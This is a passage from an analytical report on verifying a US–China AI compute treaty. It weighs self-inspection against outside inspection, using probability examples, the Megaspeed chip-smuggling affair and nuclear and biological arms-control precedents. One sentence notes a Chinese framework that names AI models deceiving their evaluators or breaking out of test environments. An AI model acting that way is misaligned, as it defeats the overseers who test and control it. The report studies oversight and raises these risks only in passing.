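A government has a stake in the result when it inspects its own companies. If secret training puts one of them ahead, the country benefits, while disclosing it would start a dispute with the rival and probably mean losing the model. How tempted a government is to hide a violation depends on what it believes. Scher and colleagues think everybody loses a race to superintelligence, so they call the incentive to cheat illusory. A government that agreed with them would want to catch its own violators. But its rival cannot verify what it believes, and governments may accept the danger and still disagree about what to do. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer a less capable AI industry under their own control to an international arrangement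 that exposes research and constrains the military.

Findings can disappear even if nobody orders a cover-up. An inspector's report may pass through a team leader, the head of an agency and a political office before it reaches the other party. Each may depend on people or companies that the finding would embarrass, and each can ask for more evidence or decide that an undeclared cluster was a paperwork error. If each of the three passes on 63% of the findings it receives, about a quarter reach the other party (0.63³ ≈ 0.25).

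When a government inspects its own companies, the other government cannot check the result, because it receives the same clean report whether the companies complied, the inspectors missed a violation or the inspecting government suppressed one. Even if every inspected building is clean, there could be an undeclared cluster elsewhere, and finding just one would prove a violation. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main challenges of AI verification.

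Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration of chips could work, because China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding some. They warn that this could undermine the whole agreement. An honest government would get little credit for clean reports, yet it would still face the full consequences of reporting a violation. It might also hold back some chips in case its rival had done the same, and would then have chips of its own to hide.

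### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that one party initially sees a 20% chance that the other is cheating, and that inspectors would find a violation 80% of the time. They never raise a false alarm. If honest outside inspectors report that they found nothing, the remaining possibilities are that the country is cheating and they missed it, or that it is complying. The chance of cheating falls to about 5%:

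(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose that the country inspects itself and reports only a quarter of the violations it finds. Its inspectors are just as good, but a violation leads to a report only 20% of the time (0.8 × 0.25), so a cheating country delivers a clean report 80% of the time. The chance of cheating falls only to about 17%:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17

Improving the home inspectors hardly changes this result. The table compares them with outsiders of different quality.

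| Inspectors | Violations they find | Findings reported | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 80% | All | 5% |
| Outside, with poor access | 50% | All | 11% |
| Own government | 80% | A quarter | 17% |
| Own government, with perfect inspectors | 100% | A quarter | 16% |
| Own government | 80% | None | 20% |

Honest outsiders who miss half of all violations thus provide more assurance than perfect inspectors whose government suppresses three findings out of four.

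Repeating the inspection helps much less when the government controls the report. If honest outsiders make a second, independent search and again find nothing, the chance of cheating falls to about 1%. But a government that suppressed a finding last year will probably suppress it again this year. Suppose the figure of a quarter means that one cheating government in four reports everything its inspectors find and the other three always hide what theirs find. Then no number of clean reports can bring the chance of cheating below about 16%, because the governments that hide findings issue a clean report every time.

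Separating the two kinds of violation also changes the calculation. Suppose the initial 20% is split evenly between the risk of a company violation and the risk of a state-backed one, and the government reports every company violation it finds but no state-backed ones. After a clean report, the chance of a company violation falls from 10% to about 2%, while the chance of a state-backed one rises slightly, from 10% to 11%, because the report is evidence against a company violation but not against a state-backed one. The report would therefore be useful to a rival worried mainly about reckless companies, but not to one worried about a secret government project.

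The other party can learn something from a long series of reports. If it expects each of 200 companies to have a 2% chance of committing a violation in a given year, and inspectors to find 80% of violations, an honest government should report about three a year. An honest government would have only about a 4% chance of reporting none in a given year, so several such years would look suspicious. A dishonest government could reach the expected number by reporting a few small companies and leaving out the important ones.

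A more demanding test would use a violation that the other country has already discovered. If American intelligence knew of a cluster of smuggled AI chips in a Chinese warehouse, Washington could wait to see whether Chinese inspectors reported it. This would take time and would test only Beijing's honesty about its companies.

### The case about China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services, is also an office of the Communist Party. If it found a violation that the leadership wanted to keep secret, no independent court or legislature could force it to disclose it. Friedman considers China's system poorly suited to independent auditing, truthful disclosure of military-linked activity, and limits on the Party's discretion that outsiders could trust. An agreement could require an independent Chinese inspectorate, but the leadership would still appoint its staff and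 could dismiss them.

The state also has a strong interest in the companies' success. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee about a Chinese AI effort, supported by national programs, that extends from chips and data centers to models and their applications. Chinese inspectors who closed a leading laboratory's cluster would therefore set back a national goal.

Local officials can undermine China's inspections of its own companies. Cities and provinces compete for AI companies and data centers, which bring investment and prestige, and an official who attracted a company has reason to warn it before an inspection. Local governments have interfered with air-pollution monitors for similar reasons. Beijing might want to stop a violation but not know about it, so it could mistakenly report in good faith that there was none. Inspectors sent from the capital would reduce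 this risk, since they don't depend on the local government.

The weak independence of Chinese regulators matters less when Beijing wants to stop a company's violations. Friedman credits China with considerable ability to direct its firms, and the Party has committees inside many of them. A company that defied a direct order from the leadership would take an enormous risk. Beijing might therefore control its companies better than Washington could control its own, but find it harder to convince others that it had.

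China's motive for a state-backed violation is also less certain than American debate often assumes. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than to achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks). If so, China has less to gain from one very large secret training run. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* notes that China's action plan of July 2025 emphasised collaboration and dialogue. Washington could not rely on either piece of evidence, because a government can change its aims without announcing it.

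### The case about the United States

A Chinese official could reasonably ask why the US government, given its AI strategy, would report one of its leading companies to Beijing. President Trump's strategy is titled "Winning the Race", and Congress held a hearing in January 2026 on how to advance it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Just Security describes the strategy's aim as American dominance in AI through faster innovation, lighter regulation and the promotion of American technology abroad. A summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also lists a review of actions by the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that investigates companies for unfair practices.

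The government also depends on the companies it would inspect. Most people who know how to run a frontier training cluster work for them, so an inspection agency would have to hire from the companies, borrow their experts or rely on their explanations. An inspector who hopes to work for a laboratory later has a reason not to offend it. American military and intelligence agencies also use these companies' models and might object to an inspection that interrupted their access.

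Plan A would use independent evaluators to make up for an agency's lack of expertise. Friedman replies that evaluators reduce how much the agency needs to know but don't give it legal authority or the power to enforce its decisions. The laboratories are private, several agencies have overlapping powers, and companies can challenge orders in court. The US government might therefore struggle to enforce even an agreement it sincerely wanted to keep. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, describes American domestic governance as an area that the team is "especially uncertain about" and that falls outside its main expertise.

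Courts can slow an inspection agency, but they also make its findings more credible. Judges, members of Congress and journalists can expose a finding that the administration has hidden, and the opposition party would have reason to try. The US government has also shown that it will restrict a leading company. In 2026 it temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism. But in that case the danger was to Americans. If a secret model put the United States further ahead, that lead would alarm Beijing but appeal to US officials, who could use classification to hide the model from most of the people who might object.

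A suppressed finding seems more likely to become public in the United States than in China. But neither country could rely on the other's institutions to rule out a small classified project, the kind of violation that self-inspection provides the least evidence about.

### What self-inspection does well

Only the host government has the legal powers needed for a thorough search. Scher and colleagues expect governments to make companies report every cluster above the limit, collect financial records from chip distributors, interview technicians who build data centers, and call in the police if they suspect concealment. Foreign officials could do none of this on their own authority. Wasil and colleagues classify even on-site visits as "access-dependent", meaning that they work only if the host country lets the inspectors in.

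These powers matter most for small sites. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect difficulties below 100. An agreement as strict as the MIRI draft would therefore depend on domestic authorities for the clusters that foreign intelligence is likely to miss.

A national regulator also knows the companies better and costs less. It has their licences, tax records and earlier inspection reports, and its staff speak the language. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's domestic rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. The post guesses that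 similar rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. The comparison is loose, since a pharmacist gains less from one missing box of pills than a government does from a secret training run, but it suggests that routine inspection of an industry can be affordable.

Using domestic inspectors could greatly reduce the number of foreign inspectors needed. Suppose a country has 5,000 sites, and each needs a visit every quarter by two inspectors for two days. That is 80,000 working days a year, or about 360 full-time inspectors. If they came from abroad, the host would have to admit and escort them all, and it would worry about the secrets they might see. If domestic inspectors made the routine visits and foreign inspectors repeated a random 5% of the sites once a year, five foreign inspectors would be enough.

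These repeat visits would also discourage false reports. If the government had falsified its reports on 50 of the 5,000 sites, outsiders who rechecked 250 at random would have a 92% chance of visiting at least one of the 50. If it had falsified only one report, the chance would be 5%. Random rechecks would therefore be likely to detect widespread dishonesty but unlikely to catch a government protecting a single site.

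Outside inspectors could hardly start without the host government's own account of what it has. In international nuclear inspections, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), states declare the amount and location of the nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors then verify those declarations. A declaration also commits the government. If outsiders later find a hidden cluster in a building it certified as clean, it cannot easily claim that it never looked there.

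### Who inspects in the MIRI draft and in Plan A

Both designs give each government a large role at home, but neither relies on that government's word alone. Under the MIRI draft, each government would register its own clusters while the other parties checked inventories and accompanied the domestic authorities on inspections and transfers. Once the chips were in declared facilities, the parties would monitor them, and the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate this monitoring. It would have to pass all its information to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusion.

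Both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve a medium-sized training run in China, which removes most of the difficulty with self-inspection at that site. Elsewhere, the draft agreement still relies on the host government. A government that discovers a prohibited run must halt and report it, but a government behind the run would not do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could deliberately undermine its own search for chips, and they rely on intelligence and challenge inspections to catch this.

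The draft is weakest where a state-backed violation is most likely. It gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, and relies more on automated monitoring there. Scher and colleagues defend this as a way to make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies. But a government that wanted to hide a training run would have reason to put it in such a facility.

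Restricted research would have a similar mixture of inspectors. Each government would set up or appoint an agency to stay in contact with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but its official would then hear everything the researcher said, which would discourage researchers from revealing a state-backed project.

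A related treaty text, Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, relies less on the two governments. It assigns the continuous monitoring of declared clusters to an international body called the ISIA, whose inspectors would not report to the government whose chips they were checking. The ISIA could also re-run declared jobs at its own facility.

Under Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, each country regulates its own companies while everyone can verify what the others are doing. There would be no single global regulator. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with their own government and submit to its inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, each side could also send auditors to the other's data centers, and both would take part in auditing the chip factories. Each country's auditors would thus check the work of the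 other's regulators.

Astral Codex Ten calls the result "trustless", meaning that each side would benefit even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could. Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right that mutual audits do not remove the need for trust, but they do reduce it. Each party can compare the other's declarations with sales records, and it chooses its own auditors. It has fewer ways to protect itself if the other side disputes the auditors' findings.

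### If only one side inspects itself

Suppose that China admitted honest American inspectors, while the United States insisted on inspecting itself and sent China only its own reports, as reliable as those in the example above. After a year of clean results, the United States would put the chance of Chinese cheating at 5%, and China would put the chance of American cheating at 17%. China would have exposed its data centers and received the weaker assurance. If each government were willing to stay in the agreement only while it put the chance of the other's cheating below 10%, China would have reason to leave, even if both countries had complied fully. The United States would have the same reason to leave if the roles were reversed.

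Washington might argue that its press, courts and whistleblowers already give China much of what a foreign inspector would. This is partly true, since silence from American insiders is more informative than silence from Chinese ones. But journalists cannot enter a classified data center, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept them as a substitute for its own officials. It could instead demand equal treatment and withdraw the access it had granted. Both sides would then inspect themselves, which would be fair but would leave each with a 17% doubt. They might accept that doubt under Daley's terms, where a missed run means losing some months of warning, but probably could not under the MIRI draft.

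One-sided self-inspection makes more sense as a first step. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Washington would have a working inspection agency before negotiations began, though China could not check the agency's reports. If China responded only by creating its own agency, neither government could verify the other. The American law could address this by letting Chinese officials accompany American inspectors once China admitted American officials on the same terms.

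## How governments have policed their own companies

No government has yet inspected its AI companies on behalf of a rival, so the evidence about self-inspection comes from how governments have enforced related rules on their own companies. The closest case is American export controls on AI chips. They are an easier test than a treaty would be, because the US government imposed them to keep American technology out of China and has its own reasons to enforce them.

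### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider mentioned earlier, rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Some analysts estimate that it has bought more than $4 billion worth of the chips, according to CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story*. US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies doing so, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026.

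The Departments of Justice and Commerce gave the official account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

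A Bloomberg report, carried in Hindustan Times as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, draws much of its account of BIS's Megaspeed investigation from unnamed people. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel called the head of BIS to ask whether the bureau had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, which it had not. In the following weeks, BIS staff allegedly had to send all requests to Nvidia through their chief or get his approval, a rule that applied to no other chipmaker. They were also allegedly told not to mention Megaspeed in external communications. It is unclear whether Nvidia's lawyer asked for any of this. The Justice Department told BIS to pause its work in late 2025, and the sources say BIS has made no progress since. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia says it contacts officials to answer their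 questions and help stop smugglers.

BIS also relied on Nvidia to count the chips. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's hardware at 12 facilities in three countries, sent the results to BIS and declared in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg compared this count with trade records and found it 50,000 chips short. Nvidia then said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there. Nvidia had told officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

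The 50,000 chips could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 230 days even if they were no faster than H100s. Reporters found the gap with customs data that BIS could also have used. Malaysian records also show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest processors in November 2025, five months after Nvidia had put it on the "no sell" list, but they do not establish who sold the processors.

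The joint statement resembles what a rival would receive under self-inspection. Nobody has shown that anything in it is false, but it praises the Commerce Department's "excellent work" without mentioning the alleged limits on BIS staff or the incomplete count.

The governments hosting the chips did not fill the gap. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia had gone on elsewhere, according to Arab News. Megaspeed says that investigation ended without action against it, but Singapore's police said in the autumn that inquiries were continuing. Singapore also does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, and an American self-inspection agency would face the same limit in countries outside the agreement.

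### Treasury against Commerce

If Megaspeed diverted chips, the case began as a violation by the company. Whether the US government then tolerated it depends on why the Commerce Department took so long to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Anyone selling American technology to a company on that list needs a licence, which the department usually refuses.

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop* for Axios, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, in the White House Situation Room. According to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick to act since autumn 2025, but he had resisted because listing the company could worsen trade tensions with China. Asked on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the list, he allegedly said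 he didn't know and would look into it. A Commerce spokesperson called the report false and said no such conversation took place.

The departments disagreed about whether to list Megaspeed. Bessent said on television on 13 November that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured listing it for months but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

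Accounts of the president's role conflict. Fakti.bg's *The Nvidia Scandal Shakes the Trump Administration*, citing Axios, says Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips at least three times in 2026, which would mean a department failed to carry out his decisions. A GZERO Media commentary says he heard about the links between Nvidia's chief executive and Alice Huang in autumn 2025 and chose to do nothing. Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. American reporters with sources in the White House have not settled which account is right, so Beijing could hardly expect to do better when investigating a violation that concerned China.

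There are also allegations of private interest. The New York Times reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. It also reported that the operator of a Malaysian data center meant to serve a Chinese technology company is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. No official inquiry has confirmed an improper motive, and the White House says Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick. Lutnick is due to give the Senate Banking Committee a sworn interview on 17 December, after its chairman threatened to compel one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*).

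The delay ended after the affair became a public scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and resigned on 12 November. News reports said the affair was with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the suspicion groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November, its first additions since October 2025. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang the same day. Trump said he had "convinced them" and given assurances on national security, according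 to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

The department acted 11 days after Huang resigned, when the investigation had been running for about two years. The timing suggests that publicity mattered more than new evidence, though no official has said so. By then, thirteen months had passed since the first press report on the investigation, more than enough time for the 230-day training run.

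Prosecutors have meanwhile pursued other smugglers. According to the joint statement, six investigations since Trump returned to office have involved 17 defendants. In March 2026, prosecutors charged an American executive, the founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Enforcement seems to have been weakest where it might have disrupted a trade truce or upset an important company.

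Under an AI agreement, the first of those pressures would work in the opposite direction. Beijing would want American violators caught, so an administration that valued good relations with China would have a reason to pursue those violators. A company as important as Nvidia would still have influence.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The American failure was partly due to the law. A rule of October 2023 prohibited exporting advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether renting the chips to such an entity counted. In early 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a stricter Biden administration rule and would replace it. The replacement did not come until November 2026, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US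 to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Most companies believed this renting was legal. BIS now says it was always illegal, a position that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules. Lawyers also doubt the bureau's authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law that never passed. If a treaty left its rules this unclear, a government could call the same cluster lawful or unlawful as it suited, and its inspectors could report no violations without lying.

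The new rule is more precise. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is

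12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is close to the 780 chips that could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in thirty days at half speed. The US government has already written a rule for clusters about as small as those a strict treaty would have to find, although it applies only to foreign data centers.

Two of its provisions would also be useful in an agreement. Data centers that share work count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster. If an operator can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must presume a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove what is happening inside a building they aren't allowed to enter. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

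The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters if the supplier files monthly reports. In an agreement with China, such an exemption would look like the favouritism Beijing expects, even if Washington has good reasons to think its own companies are less likely to divert chips to China.

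BIS (2026) announced the rule with an unusual note that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of the split within the government. The split was useful because one department could push through what another had delayed. A self-inspection system could gain a similar benefit by giving two agencies the power to inspect and to report abroad. Neither agency could then suppress a finding alone, although this would not help if the president wanted the finding suppressed.

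### Self-policing by accord and audits by law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page document, the signatories say they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Trump said the accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect" and was "morally binding".

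Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. By law, such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The article argues that the accord meets none of these tests, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise to "believe" that it "should" do something. The accord uses the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

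A company could therefore ignore the accord without committing a violation, so the government would have nothing to enforce. If Washington offered China this kind of arrangement as self-inspection, Beijing would have to trust the companies as well as the US government.

Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois SB 315 requires audits. When the law requires an audit, a developer that refuses one breaks the law whatever the audit would have found, and someone has the authority to act on the refusal.

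Beijing would also find a state's finding somewhat more credible than a federal agency's. A governor or state attorney general does not answer to the president and may belong to the other party, so the White House could not simply order a state to drop a case. But these state laws concern safety practices and do not require a count of chips. States also have no authority over classified federal facilities, and Congress could override their laws.

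### What Chinese regulators can inspect

China's binding rules give regulators more access to AI companies than American federal law does. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulators can examine a provider's training data, the labels people attached to it, and its algorithms. Some services also have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that this lets regulators scrutinise how the underlying model was trained.

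The rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. They do not cover military projects or laboratories that train models only for internal use. They also omit much of what an AI hardware agreement would cover, since they set no limit on compute and require no register of chips. A Chinese inspector could use them to question a chatbot company about its data but would need a new law to demand a count of the processors in its data center.

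The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee published in 2026, comes closer to the concerns behind the treaty proposals. It names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But it is only guidance, and Zhao notes that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access during training. American federal law also gives them no such right.

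Little is known about how Beijing would treat a leading AI company that broke a chip limit, though it has punished national champions before. Its market regulator fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its dominant position, and the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion in 2022 for breaking data laws. These cases support the view that Chinese companies cannot defy the leadership. They are weaker evidence about self-inspection, because in both cases the leadership wanted to make the companies more obedient and did not have to report violations to a foreign rival.

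There is less evidence on smuggled chips. China has no duty to enforce American export controls, and there appears to be no public case of a Chinese company losing a cluster because its chips were smuggled. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports, initially to make companies follow official advice to buy domestic chips. If the report is correct, Beijing can police chip imports when this serves its industrial policy.

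The Montreal Protocol offers a better test of how China handles a violation that foreigners discover. It required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018, American scientists reported that world emissions were rising again, and a year later measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. By then, campaigners had found Chinese factories that admitted using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government at first questioned whether this use could explain the whole increase, but it stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

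This was apparently a company violation that local officials had missed or ignored, and national inspectors dealt with it once they had reason to look. But the foam makers were small firms without strategic value. CFC-11 also drifts across borders, so foreign scientists could measure both the violation and its end without Chinese permission, whereas data centers release nothing comparable.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

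Self-policing can fail completely when the state itself commits the violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Article IV obliges each government to prohibit and prevent such work on its own territory. A government that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

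The Soviet government helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that also made medical products. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present this explanation, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and expert on biological weapons, found it plausible. He rejected it only after he led a team to the city in 1992 and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

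The first senior insider to expose the programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Suppose that only 1,000 people had known enough to reveal it. One defector in about 16 years would then mean a yearly chance of around 0.006% per person:

1 ÷ (1,000 × 16) ≈ 0.00006

The earlier estimate for whistleblowers at a covert site used 1%, or 0.1% for a carefully selected team. The Soviet case is a harsh test of those figures, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad and few staff saw the whole programme. It still suggests that a determined state with closed borders can keep a large project secret for much longer than the figures imply.

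A biological laboratory is easier to hide than 100,000 chips because it needs little power and can pass for a vaccine plant. The precedent is therefore most relevant to a covert site of a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

### Euratom, ABACC and national accounts

Nuclear safeguards also rely heavily on governments to count their own nuclear material, but other governments generally accept the results. The dispute over Euratom shows how this came about. Six West European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, and inspectors employed by the European Commission have checked their civil nuclear plants ever since. During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that a group of American allies would be inspecting itself. The Europeans did not want a second set of inspectors in their plants.

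Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom kept its inspectors and its accounts of nuclear material, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gained the right to verify Euratom's findings with its own measurements. Since 1992 the two bodies have shared equipment and divided tasks to avoid duplication, but the IAEA still draws its own conclusions.

Euratom would be stronger than ordinary self-inspection even without the IAEA, because its inspectors work for a supranational body that can penalise companies directly. In 1990 the European Commission placed a German fuel manufacturer, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration for four months after undeclared uranium left its plant for the United States. But Euratom's powers do not cover material for military use, including French warheads.

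Argentina and Brazil are a closer parallel to the US and China because they were rivals. Both built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards in the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilian governments replaced the military regimes, the two presidents began visiting each other's secret plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The inspectors are mostly on loan from the national nuclear authorities, so the permanent staff can be small.

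ABACC removes the main weakness of self-inspection, since an Argentine inspector has no reason to protect a Brazilian plant. Other governments might still have feared that the two countries would cover for each other, so a four-way agreement signed later in 1991 let the IAEA verify ABACC's findings. By then, however, neither government was seeking a bomb. The inspections proved to each that the other had already decided against one, which is easier than restraining a government that still wants one.

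Most other non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep their own accounts of their nuclear material, and the IAEA audits these accounts with independent measurements.

This arrangement failed in Iraq. Iraq's accounts of its declared nuclear material passed inspection throughout the 1980s while the government ran a large secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Inspectors learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA had checked what Iraq declared but had little power to look for what was missing. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which requires governments that accept it to declare more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places.

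The protocol soon led to a rare case of a government reporting its own side. In August 2004, a few months after bringing the protocol into force, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The government said they had acted without its knowledge. Inspectors had already been asking for access to related laboratories, so the government had reason to think they might find out anyway. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

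### When other governments accept self-inspection

| Case | Who was responsible | What outsiders could check | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed (alleged) | A company, with alleged official toleration | Trade records | Press reports and a dispute between departments |
| CFC-11 in China | Companies | Emissions, from abroad | Foreign measurements |
| Soviet biological weapons | The state | Almost nothing | An accident and a defector |
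| Iraq before 1991 | The state | Declared sites only | Inspections after a war |
| South Korea's enrichment | Scientists, according to their government | Declared sites and some others | The government's own report |

Home inspectors were most useful where outsiders could take their own measurements, because those measurements could expose a cover-up. If being caught in a cover-up would hurt a government ten times as much as admitting the violation, the government does better to admit it when outside checks have more than a 10% chance of exposing it. That threshold rises if the government also gains from secrecy. South Korea gained almost nothing from 200 milligrams of uranium, but a government that had secretly trained the world's most capable model might gain a great deal. An AI agreement would therefore need outside checks that are much more likely to expose a violation.

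Those checks also have to reach beyond the declared sites, as Iraq showed. The rules have to be clear enough for an inspector to recognise a violation, yet the US government spent three years without settling whether renting a chip to a Chinese company broke its own law. Inspectors also need some protection from officials with other priorities. Euratom and ABACC provide it by employing or exchanging inspectors across borders, so that no single ministry controls the report. BIS had no such protection, if the accounts of its staff are right.

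Nuclear safeguards have another advantage that would be hard to reproduce in an AI agreement. Most governments that accept safeguards have decided that they don't want nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed countries keep their military material outside the system. The United States and China both want advanced AI, and their armed forces use it. Inspectors would have to restrain the two countries with the most to gain from cheating, including in their military data centers.

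## Foreign and international inspectors, and the secrets they would see

Self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by a UN scientific advisory board. Under a US–China agreement, the outside inspectors could be foreign officials from the rival government or staff of an international inspectorate. Either would see things that an honest government has good reason to keep secret.

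### Who inspects under existing treaties

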